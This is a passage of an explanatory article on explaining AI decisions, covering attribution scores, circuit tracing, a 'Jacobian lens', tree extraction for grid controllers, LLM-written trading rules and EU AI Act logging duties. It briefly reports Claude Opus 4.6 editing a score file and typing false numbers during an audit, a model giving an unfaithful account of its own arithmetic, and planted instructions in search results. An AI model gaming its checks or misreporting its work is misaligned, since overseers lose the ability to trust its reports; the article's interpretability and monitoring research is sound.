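| 25°C | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Only the temperature differs from the reference, so the whole change in output is attributed to it. In both versions the score is 0.02 − 0 = 0.02. An engineer who saw only this score couldn't tell that, on a slightly warmer day, version A would raise the voltage more and version B would raise it less. A score of zero could also mislead, because a controller can produce the same output at 20°C as at 0°C and still react sharply to a change of one degree.

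Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for any such pair of behaviours. Suppose an engineer has a rule that uses the score to identify falling controllers, and it recognises every one of them at least 80% of the time. Then there is some rising controller that the rule also labels as falling at least 80% of the time, so the rule does no better than ignoring the score and guessing "falling" at random 80% of the time.

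This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training networks on real datasets and checking whether the scores predicted how the output would respond to changes in an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing. LIME and plain gradients (the rate at which the output changes as an input changes) could do better on simple tables of numbers, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

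The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where most methods give the right answer, and it doesn't rule out using gradients for very small changes. Most usefully, it doesn't affect the direct approach of changing the input and running the model again, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once the investigator has defined the question. For the feeder controller, an engineer could replay the afternoon at every temperature from −10°C to 40°C in a fraction of a second and plot the result.

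Grouping inputs that move together can also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups instead. In the example with the copied input, both versions of the Shapley value give the pair a score of 10. The fund would learn that the share price mattered, but not which exchange's price the model used.

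### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful to it. A completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model and make the model unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. She used this to argue for building readable models from the start.

The conclusion doesn't always follow, because a model can be more complicated than its behaviour. This small network uses two units:

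output = max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

The output always equals x, so "it returns its input" is a simpler explanation that is always correct. But trained networks can rarely be described so briefly, and it is reasonable to expect Rudin's claim to hold for them.

The usual reply is that an explanation of one decision has to hold only near that decision. For the feeder controller, this works remarkably well. As long as none of its 128 hidden units switches between passing on its sum and passing on zero, the whole network is exactly equal to a single linear formula with ten multipliers and a constant. On the afternoon in question, the formula might be:

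change in voltage = 0.4 × (1.01 − far-end voltage)

For the recorded value of 0.96, the formula gives 0.02, which is the command the controller sent. The other nine multipliers are zero. An engineer can check the formula by replaying the decision with 0.95 and seeing whether the controller sends 0.024, as the formula predicts. The engineer can also calculate how far each reading can move before a unit switches and the formula stops being exact.

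That range may be too small for the question. Suppose the temperature sensor was stuck at −5°C when the true temperature was 20°C. The formula is exact around −5°C and gives temperature no weight there. But the controller might have units that switch at 10°C, so at the true temperature it might have left the voltage alone. The engineer would then miss the fault even though the explanation was correct. A local explanation is good evidence about small changes, but many investigations are about large ones, such as a broken sensor or a fake article.

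SHAP's scores are also called local because they concern one decision, but they compare that decision's input with reference inputs that may be far from it, so they can be wrong about the effects of even tiny changes. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes these scores from global ones, which don't depend on a particular input. The fund could use a global score to learn which signals its model relies on in general, but not why the model sold one stock on one morning.

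### Tracing a circuit inside a language model

Attribution scores describe how a model's output depends on its inputs, but not the steps in between. Researchers have to look inside the model to find those steps. The model's individual units are hard to interpret because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things, and the model may spread one concept across many units.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, published a method developed at Anthropic for getting around this. It has four steps:

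1. They train a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks using "features", which are replacement units that are mostly inactive. Training rewards the network for accuracy and for keeping few features active at once. The researchers then label features by reading texts that activate them. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, for example.
2. For the prompt they want to study, they add corrections for the imitation's errors and copy the original model's attention. The imitation's output now matches the original exactly.
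3. They draw a graph of how the active features influence each other and the next token. The influence of one feature on another is its activation multiplied by the weight connecting them. They then remove the least important features.
4. They suppress or swap features in the original model, and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

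The addition example is the best known because the model also gave its own explanation. When asked for 36 + 59, it answered 95. The graph showed two calculations running side by side. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other found that the last digit was 5, because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had used the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from text written by people.

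A person can check this circuit to some extent. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although the same logic predicts 92. The circuit is broadly right but not precise enough to predict every result.

### How much the circuits leave out

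Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

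The largest imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had a reconstruction error of about 22%. The corrections in step 2 keep this error out of the output but don't explain it. When Ameisen and colleagues studied a request to write malware, disguised with scrambled spelling, the graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of correction terms, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. Tracing may also fail on planted text, because an attacker can deliberately write in an unusual way.

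Matching the output also doesn't guarantee that the imitation works the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features in both. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Copying the attention also means that the graph shows what information attention moved from one part of the text to another, but not why. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model chose B because features had marked B as the correct answer. It didn't show how the model determined that B was correct. A graph of a trading agent's choice between buying, selling and holding might leave out the same step. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns too.

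Each graph explains only one token, so tracing the share sale could require many graphs. The graph for "sell" might lead back to the agent's own sentence about the lawsuit, and the investigator would then need graphs for the words in that sentence to see whether the analyst's rating had prompted it. If the paragraph had 100 tokens and each graph took three hours, the work would take 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

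Anthropic (2025) released its tools for use on popular models with published weights, so a fund that runs such a model could try them. Lindsey and colleagues' examples include poems, medical diagnoses and arithmetic, but no trades or switching commands.

### Reading words the model hasn't written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presented by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, describes a quicker way to look inside a model, called the Jacobian lens. At any layer, the lens lists words that the model's internal state makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

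A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one list changes when each number in another list changes slightly. The researchers calculate, for each layer, how small changes there affect the model's final layer, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. If h is the list of numbers at some layer, J is that layer's average Jacobian and U is the table the model normally uses to turn its final layer into word scores, then:

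word scores = U × normalised(J × h)

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example that a person can easily check. Claude had to state the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the word list, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, which shows that the pattern was a cause of the answer.

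Some other examples are closer to what an investigator of a trading agent would need. When Claude read search results containing planted instructions, the list included "injection" and "fake". In an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false numbers. For the share sale, an investigator could look for "downgrade" while the agent was writing about the lawsuit. If the word appeared, the investigator could swap it for "upgrade" and continue the run to test whether it affected what the agent did.

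An empty list would be much weaker evidence, because the patterns that the lens detects make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed these patterns, Claude could hardly do multi-step reasoning, but it could still write fluently, answer multiple-choice questions and judge whether a text was positive or negative about as well as before. An agent might therefore react to the tone of an analyst's report without anything showing up in the lens. The basic version of the lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, which excludes many financial terms.

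### More than one correct circuit

Two investigators can find different circuits for the same decision, and both circuits can pass their tests. Suppose two units in the feeder controller, A and B, each output 1 when the far-end voltage is below 0.97, and the controller raises the voltage if A + B is at least 1. One investigator removes A and finds that B is enough to produce the command. The other removes B and finds that A is enough. Both circuits work, and neither can be made any smaller.

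Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that this happens in small trained networks. They searched networks that compute simple logical functions and found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. If this is also true of larger models, a fund and a customer suing it could each hire an expert who presents a different, well-tested account of the same trade.

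The choice of tool also affects the result. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of imitation network on a prompt about capital cities. One produced a chain of seven steps consisting entirely of features for Copenhagen, and the other collapsed these into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may omit steps that the model took. Larger imitation networks also tend to split concepts more finely. Across twelve prompts that the model completed with "during", no single feature was active every time.

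Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in a small network. The feeder controller's 128 hidden units have 2¹²⁸ possible subsets, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A computer testing a billion a second would need about 10²² years. Better search methods don't test every subset, but Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2024 that many versions of the problem are intractable in the worst case, some of them even when an approximate answer is enough. As with the impossibility theorem for attribution, typical networks may be easier than the worst case. Researchers do find useful circuits, but they usually can't prove that a circuit is the smallest or that they haven't missed another.

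### Explaining a decision before it takes effect

Wilson says one of the main obstacles in finance is the difficulty of producing instant, understandable explanations during fast transactions. How serious this is depends on the system. The estimates below use the invented examples, in which the agent took 48 seconds from receiving the articles to sending the order. "One at a time" means the agent finishes each run before starting the next.

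| Decision | Time in which it happens | Explanation | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade by a very small network | Microseconds | Exact local formula | About as long again as the decision |
| Voltage correction on the feeder | Several seconds to a minute | Shapley values for ten readings | A few seconds |
| Share sale by the agent | 48 seconds | 100 reruns without one article | 80 minutes, one at a time |
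| Share sale by the agent | 48 seconds | Shapley values for the holdings, the price and three articles | 43 hours, one at a time |
| Share sale by the agent | 48 seconds | Circuit behind one word | Hours for a short prompt, unknown for 10,000 tokens |

The Shapley calculation for the feeder covers 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of known and unknown readings. Using 1,000 recorded moments to fill in the unknown readings means running the network about a million times, which is quick because each run needs only about 4,800 multiplications. The agent's five items have only 32 combinations, but testing each combination 100 times takes 3,200 runs of a large model.

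A utility can compute the local formula quickly enough to save it with every command. In high-speed trading, doubling the decision time would lose trades, so a firm would compute the formula later from the recorded inputs. A learned controller that had to disconnect a faulty line within hundredths of a second could produce its formula in time, but no operator could read it before the breaker opened.

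The Jacobian lens could run while a language model agent works. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B, reading one layer takes about 1.1 billion multiplications per token, compared with about 70 billion for the model. Reading five layers would add about 8% to the model's multiplications. The fund could automatically pause an order if "fake" or "injection" appeared in the lens's output, without waiting for a full explanation.

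With enough machines, the fund could also run the 100 reruns simultaneously, in about 48 seconds. For a fund that trades a few times a day, waiting another minute before a $200,000 sale would usually cost little, although the computing bill would be about 100 times higher. If the agent sold in only 55 of the 100 reruns, a manager could look at the order before it went out.

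## Can the system be built so that its decisions are readable?

Engineers can sometimes replace a small learned controller with a set of comparisons that a person can follow, and in the few published tests below this did not reduce performance. In trading, a language model can write a program for people to review, and then only the program trades. Each decision becomes easy to trace, but it can remain unclear why the system has those particular rules. A program that depends on a news article also still needs something to read the article.

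### The case for readable models

The best-known argument for readable models is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin calls a model interpretable if it has a form that people in the field can use directly, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few terms. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't differ from the computation. A separate explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about which inputs the model used.

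Rudin calls it a myth, though one many researchers believe, that readable models are less accurate on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful quantities such as debts or voltages. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity network, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more from reading the models, which exposed errors in the data, than from the choice of algorithm. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to build an opaque model and then explain it, and readable models did just as well as opaque ones.

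She expects this because many different models usually fit limited data almost equally well, and a large enough set of good models probably includes a simple one. This is a conjecture, and the simple model can be hard to find.

Rudin concedes that readable models take more computing and expertise to build, but considers the extra effort worth it to avoid a flawed high-stakes decision. Some object that opaque models find patterns people would miss, but she replies that a readable model might find them too, depending on the skill of whoever builds it. She thinks only policy can overcome the commercial obstacle, which is that a company that charges for each prediction can't easily sell three rules that fit on a card. She proposes, among other things, requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

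Most of her examples are single predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay. A controller's command changes the next readings it receives, so small errors can build up. Evidence from credit scoring therefore doesn't settle whether a readable controller would work.

### Turning a network into a tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no comparisons. Each answer leads to another comparison or to a leaf, which gives the action. Standard software can fit a tree to a table of situations and correct actions. Nobody has such a table for a new controller, but a trained network can supply one. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe a method called VIPER:

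1. Run the network in a simulator and record each situation with the action it chose.
2. Fit a tree to these examples.
3. Let the tree control the simulator and record the situations it reaches.
4. Look up what the network would have done in each new situation, add these examples to the table and fit another tree.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the tree that performs best.

Steps 3 and 4 matter because the tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't. If the feeder network never lets the voltage at the far end of the line fall below 0.955, the first table contains no examples below that value. A tree that reacts slightly late might let the voltage fall to 0.945, where it has no examples to follow.

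VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake would be costly:

weight = expected score with the network's action − expected score with the worst action

Suppose that when both ends of the feeder are near 1.00, the network's action scores 10 and the worst action scores 9.9. When the near end is at 1.045, the scores are 10 and 2. The weights are the differences between the scores, 0.1 and 8, so the second situation counts 80 times as much when the software fits the tree.

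With this weighting, the trees were about a tenth the size of those from an older method. Trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes (comparisons and leaves) matched the networks' perfect scores at balancing a pole on a cart and at two versions of the game Pong. These are easy tasks with a handful of inputs, and the Pong trees received the positions of the ball and paddle instead of the picture. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees don't offer the best available trade-off between size and performance.

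Programs are also readable, but Bastani and colleagues note that an earlier method for finding short programs did worse than neural networks even at balancing a pole.

### One command as four comparisons

Suppose the utility replaces the feeder network with a tree. On the afternoon in question, with 1.01 at the near end and 0.96 at the far end, the trace might be:

| Comparison | Reading | Answer |
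|---|---|---|
| Is the near-end voltage above 1.03? | 1.01 | No |
| Is the far-end voltage below 0.97? | 0.96 | Yes |
| Is it later than 16:00? | 16:40 | Yes |
| Is the far-end voltage below 0.95? | 0.96 | No: raise the voltage by 0.02 |

The engineer couldn't tell from the network whether the hour, a stuck temperature sensor or the low voltage had led to the command. In the tree, no comparison on the path uses temperature, so the sensor made no difference. The engineer can also look up whether the branch for earlier times ends in a different action. If it does, the low voltage and the hour both mattered.

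The trace doesn't show why the tree has a threshold at 16:00. The fitting software put it there because the network's behaviour changed around that time in the simulation. If customers later buy electric cars and demand peaks at 21:00, the threshold may be wrong. But an engineer can see and question it, which isn't possible with 4,929 weights.

A tree's command also changes abruptly. This one might raise the voltage by 0.02 at a reading of 0.9699 and do nothing at 0.9701, so a noisy sensor could make the transformer switch back and forth. To avoid this, the utility could use a formula, which would respond smoothly, or require the voltage to stay low for a minute before the tree acts.

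Real feeders are more complicated. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* lists voltage regulators, capacitor banks, smart inverters and batteries among the devices a controller may have to coordinate. Five devices with five settings each have 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, and a single tree needs at least one leaf for every combination it might choose. *MAVIPER* (2022) adapts tree extraction to several controllers acting together. Each tree can then be smaller, but an engineer has to work out how the trees interact.

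### A tree can be traceable and still too large to understand

A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten comparisons for each decision, so anyone can trace a single command. But to understand how the controller behaves in general, someone would have to understand 1,024 rules and how they fit together. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. She also points out that a large model's individual decisions can still have small explanations.

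A small explanation is enough to settle a dispute about one command, but a utility deciding whether to install the controller needs to know about every command it might send. Software can check every branch of a decision tree much more easily than it can check a neural network. Bastani and colleagues checked whether their tree could ever lose a toy version of Pong and found a case in which it did. They could fix this by making the paddle slightly longer, but the equivalent fix on a power line would mean buying better equipment to compensate for the controller's weakness.

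### A tree that outperformed its network

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) tried tree extraction on a simulated transmission grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Their controllers chose among 219 switching actions that reroute power when a line is close to overloading, rather than adjusting voltage.

A network with two layers of 256 units learned by trial and error. The researchers then recorded its choices whenever a line was above 85% of its limit. From these they fitted a single tree with at most 100 leaves and a random forest, which combines the outputs of 100 larger trees. They tested everything on 100 periods that they had kept out of training, each lasting up to three weeks, with a decision every five minutes:

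| Controller | Average steps survived, out of 6,048 | Periods survived to the end |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1,584 | 3 |
| Neural network | 3,884 | 37 |
| Single tree | 4,728 | 59 |
| Random forest | 4,728 | 59 |

The tree did better than the network it had learned from, but this is weak evidence that trees are better in general. The network hadn't finished learning and still chose partly at random, while the tree always took the same action in the same situation. A better-trained network might have matched the tree. The problem was also unusually easy to compress, since almost 90% of the recorded samples fell under one leaf, which stood for a single switching action.

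The tree can also survive a period while running the grid unsafely. In one such period, it briefly loaded a line above 1.2 times its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds regard the tree as a candidate that would still need separate safety filters, and they didn't test it on a larger grid.

A single decision by the forest can take about 3,550 comparisons. A patient person could follow them all, but reading all 190,628 nodes in the forest at ten seconds each would take about 530 hours. Despite its size, the forest performed no better than the single tree here.

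The single tree would be a poor explanation of the network. It matched the network's first choice in 78.3% of test situations. By one measure of importance, the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on how the equipment was connected. The tree's trace is faithful only if the tree is making the decisions. If a grid operator kept the network running and showed its staff the tree's reasons, they would often see the wrong reason for the right action.

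### Letting a language model write the program

A firm can also use a language model before trading starts instead of during it. The model proposes a strategy and writes it as a program, people review and test the program, and only the program trades. If the fund in the invented example worked this way, the program might contain this line:

if last price < 0.92 × average price over 50 days, sell 5,000 shares

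The average price is $44, so the threshold is 0.92 × $44 = $40.48. The last price, $40.20, is below that, so the program sells. Anyone can check the calculation, and a computer can replay it in a fraction of a second. The lawsuit can't have influenced the sale directly because the program doesn't take news as input.

Man Group, a London-based investment firm that manages more than $225 billion, does something similar. In July 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* reported that its Man Numeric unit had begun using AlphaGPT, a system that looks for ideas in data, writes code for them and tests them on historical data. The signals are rule-based, according to Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery*. AlphaGPT is a different project from Alpha-GPT, a research system that Wang, Yuan and colleagues describe in *Alpha-GPT*.

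Ziang Fang, a portfolio manager at Man Numeric who wrote the firm's article on AlphaGPT, described the process in AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*. The system has to state a hypothesis with an economic rationale before testing it, and can't change the hypothesis afterwards. Developers inspect the code line by line. A signal that meets the investment committee's thresholds goes into live trading, where the firm compares its results with the predictions made during research.

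It is a little unclear how much of this has reached the market. In 2025, Hedgeweek reported several dozen approved signals. A year later, Man Group's chief technology officer, Gary Collier, said that 15 or 20 models had gone all the way through the process, according to The Transcript Desk's *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*, an edited transcript of a Bloomberg podcast. The two figures may measure different things, since a trading model can combine several signals.

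Collier said the firm always wants to be able to say why a trade happened. He contrasted its trades, which typically last from days to months, with high-frequency trading, where he said firms use huge neural networks with inscrutable outputs. These are the firm's own claims, and none of these accounts compares AlphaGPT's programs with a neural network trading the same shares.

### Why this program and not another?

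The fixed program explains each trade, but not why the firm is running it. Part of the answer is how many other programs the system tried. Suppose it tests 1,000 worthless ideas on past prices, and each has a 5% chance of looking profitable by luck:

1,000 × 0.05 = 50 worthless ideas pass

If the system could also reverse a losing idea, changing "buy" to "sell", each idea would get two chances and about 100 would pass. Man Numeric's ban on changing the hypothesis prevents the second chance, but the first 50 would still pass. AlphaGPT produces ideas in minutes rather than days, which makes the problem worse unless the thresholds also become stricter. Fang lists multiple testing among the firm's difficulties but gives no numbers. A reviewer needs a record of the rejected ideas as well as the approved one, because 50 successes out of 1,000 are much weaker evidence than 50 out of 60.

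Fang also says that AlphaGPT logs why it made each choice, and calls this "full transparency". But these logs contain the model's stated reasons, and the experiments with planted hints showed that such reasons often leave out the real influence. This matters less here than in the share sale, because the reviewers can test whether shares with a certain pattern do tend to fall, however the model came to suggest it. The danger is that a language model can write a convincing economic rationale for a pattern that arose by chance.

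An approval also doesn't prove that the reviewers understood the program, since a signature doesn't show whether someone spent a week on the code or ten minutes. A firm could test their understanding by giving them market data from days they hadn't seen and asking them to predict the program's orders. If their predictions are often wrong, they haven't read the program properly, even though it is readable in principle.

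The program also has to stay as the reviewers approved it. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) cites the investment firm Two Sigma, which agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million to settle SEC charges. A researcher there had modified live trading models without adequate oversight for almost four years. A firm can detect such changes by storing a hash of the approved version and checking the program against it at every start. The hash has to cover the settings as well as the code. Changing 0.92 to 0.98 in the fund's rule would raise the threshold to $43.12 and trigger many more sales.

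### Joining a learned model to physics

A tree's trace shows which comparisons led to a command, but not what the command was meant to achieve. A system that combines a learned model with the physics of the line can show this too. For a short feeder, the voltage drop between the two ends is roughly:

drop = R × P + X × Q

R and X are fixed properties of the line. P is the power that customers consume, and Q is reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. All four are in units that make the nominal voltage equal to 1. If R = 0.04, X = 0.05, P = 1.0 and Q = 0.2, the drop is 0.05, which matches the afternoon's readings of 1.01 and 0.96.

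A neural network now forecasts only the evening demand, at P = 1.3 and Q = 0.26. The rest is ordinary arithmetic:

1. The drop will be 0.04 × 1.3 + 0.05 × 0.26 = 0.065.
2. Without a change, the far end will fall to 1.01 − 0.065 = 0.945, which is below the limit of 0.95.
3. The utility wants a margin of 0.01, so the far end needs to be at least 0.96. The controller has to raise the voltage by at least 0.015.
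4. The transformer moves in steps of 0.01, so the controller raises the voltage by 0.02. The near end goes to 1.03, which is within its limit.

This explains the command by its purpose, which is to keep the far end within range during the evening peak. Only the forecast is opaque, and the utility can compare it with actual demand a few hours later. The design is less flexible than a network trained to control the line directly, because someone has to write the right equations and keep R and X up to date.

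Developers call some combinations of this kind neuro-symbolic AI. On 27 July 2026, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services to develop and evaluate such tools for grid operators. PNNL (2026) says the tools could help staff decide how to arrange power shutoffs during wildfires or keep power flowing during a hurricane. It presents combining machine learning with knowledge of physics as a response to language models' tendency to invent answers.

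So far these are plans. The announcement contains no test results and no explanation of how the learned and rule-based parts would fit together, so readers can't tell how much of a recommendation an operator could check. The tools would support operators' decisions rather than control the grid. The researchers will test them in the laboratory's operations centre, which PNNL (2026) described in May as a simulated control room.

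### What readability costs in trading

A small loss of accuracy can be expensive in trading. Suppose a firm places many bets that each win or lose $100. If it wins 51% of them, it makes an average of $2 a bet, and if it wins 52%, it makes $4. After trading costs of $1 a bet, its profit is $1 or $3. Rudin may be right that readable models often do about as well as opaque ones on structured data, but even a gap of one percentage point would cost this firm two-thirds of its profit. Firms competing on tiny margins therefore have a strong reason to choose the opaque model. A fund that trades a few times a week for other reasons, such as controlling risk, would lose less by choosing a readable one.

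Readable strategies are also easier to steal or exploit. A departing employee can remember one line of code but not 100,000 weights. A trader who knew that the fund sells below $40.48 could push the price just under that level and cheaply buy the shares it sells. Markets differ in this way from credit scoring, where Rudin doubts that secrecy is needed to stop people gaming a model, since a well-designed score rewards those who really do become more creditworthy. The fund can still let its own staff and regulators read the program while keeping it from competitors.

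If many firms use the same few language models to write their programs, the programs may be similar. A commentary from McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* predicts that such funds will converge on the same positions. Tushara Fernando, Man Group's head of data and AI, argued on the podcast that a firm's advantage comes from its own data, market access and expertise as well as its models. If the commentary is right, each fund could read its own program perfectly and still fail to foresee dozens of others selling at the same moment.

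### Readable rules with unreadable inputs

The fund may not want a program that ignores the news. It could have a language model read each article and rate the risk from 0 to 1, and add this rule:

if lawsuit risk > 0.7, sell 5,000 shares

If the model rates the article's "lawsuit risk" at 0.82, the trace is short and correct. An investigator can tell from it that the program would have kept the shares at a rating of 0.69, but not why the model produced 0.82. The demand forecast on the feeder is opaque too, but the utility soon learns whether it was right, whereas nobody ever observes the true value of "lawsuit risk".

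The fund can reduce the problem by asking the model for facts instead of a rating. The model could extract the amount claimed in a lawsuit, and the program could sell if that amount exceeds 10% of the company's annual profit. Suppose an article reports a $300 million claim against a company with an annual profit of $2 billion. The claim is 15% of profit, so the program sells, and a reviewer can check the $300 million against the article in a minute. But this rule would miss a small lawsuit that threatens the company's main patent, while a model rating the whole article might have caught it.

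## Who answers when the record cannot explain the decision?

A firm, and sometimes a named manager, usually has to answer for an AI system's decision even if nobody can explain it. A regulator can fine a broker for weak controls, and a court can order a manufacturer to pay for damage, without knowing what happened inside the model. Explanations matter more where liability depends on what someone intended or knew, as it does under US rules on market manipulation. The European Union's AI Act requires logs for some grid systems but not for trading systems, and its right to an explanation doesn't cover either.

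### What the AI Act requires in a log

Most of the Act's duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people notice when the system might become dangerous or has changed substantially. They must also help its provider (the company that supplies it) and its deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor how it works.

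Article 12 gives a minimum list of contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. There, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For electricity there is no such list. If the feeder controller in the invented example were high-risk, the utility and its supplier would have to work out the contents themselves:

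| What an investigator might want | Does Article 12 require it? |
|---|---|
| The ten readings, the command and the time | Probably, because they are relevant to monitoring |
| Each constraint check and its result | Not by name, though a blocked command is probably a relevant event |
| The exact weights, so that someone can replay the decision | Not mentioned |
| Why the controller raised the voltage | No |

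The Act's other duties narrow this gap a little. The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* lists risk management, data governance and technical documentation among them. Article 13 also requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. But providers could meet this requirement with a manual that explains how the controller generally behaves, without explaining why it issued a particular command.

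*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a good event log is not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what. If the feeder's safety filter handed control to an operator, an ordinary log would show the handover but perhaps not whether the operator noticed it. A record of the interaction would help settle who was in charge, but it wouldn't explain the controller's command.

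Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* gives the same minimum for deployers under Article 26. Six months is short for investigating a grid failure, since the expert panel on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal needed almost eleven months to publish its final report.

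These duties were to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Lawmakers said one reason was that technical standards were late. Systems in service by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Since utilities keep equipment for decades, a private utility that installed a learned controller in November 2027 might run it for many years without the required logs. It is unclear whether retraining the controller would count as a significant design change.

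### Which systems count as high-risk

Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the list, includes AI systems intended as "safety components" in the supply of electricity. The financial uses it includes are credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, not trading. The invented fund therefore has no logging duty under the Act, however much money its agent trades, although financial law requires records of orders.

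For the grid, the answer depends on what counts as a "safety component". After the 2026 changes, the term covers a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A system that only optimises performance doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the test "a narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

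The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* show how narrow the scope is. Software that forecasts electricity demand is out of scope. So is software that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand every 15 minutes, even though the Commission acknowledges that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about stability or shutdowns is in scope, but a system is out of scope if a human operator checks the anomalies it detects. It is hard to see how a utility would tell these last two apart. The examples accompany draft guidelines, so the final version may be clearer.

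Lawyers could argue either way about whether the feeder controller is a safety component. One of the Act's recitals (its explanatory notes) describes safety components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, and keeping the voltage steady is a routine part of running the line. But a faulty controller could push the voltage high enough to ruin customers' appliances. The safety filter is more clearly meant to protect, but it is a fixed-rule program, and another recital excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Act might therefore apply to neither.

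### Explanations as a legal right

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. The deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the article explicitly excludes critical infrastructure, and trading isn't on the high-risk list, so neither a household that lost power nor a client asking why the fund's agent sold could use the article to demand an explanation.

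The EU's data protection law contains an older right to an explanation, and AlgoSoc argues that the newer one applies only where the older one doesn't. The older right covers automated decisions about individual people, such as refusing a loan, so it wouldn't normally cover a decision to sell a company's shares or change the voltage in a street.

Case law on the older right shows what judges expect of an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complicated formula isn't an adequate explanation. It suggested that it might be enough to say how far the result would have changed with different personal data. That is much closer to rerunning a decision with one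 input changed than to publishing weights or a circuit.

### Why a firm can't blame its model

Financial regulators can hold firms responsible without a special AI law. In the UK, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires firms to state in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager personally, but it has to prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

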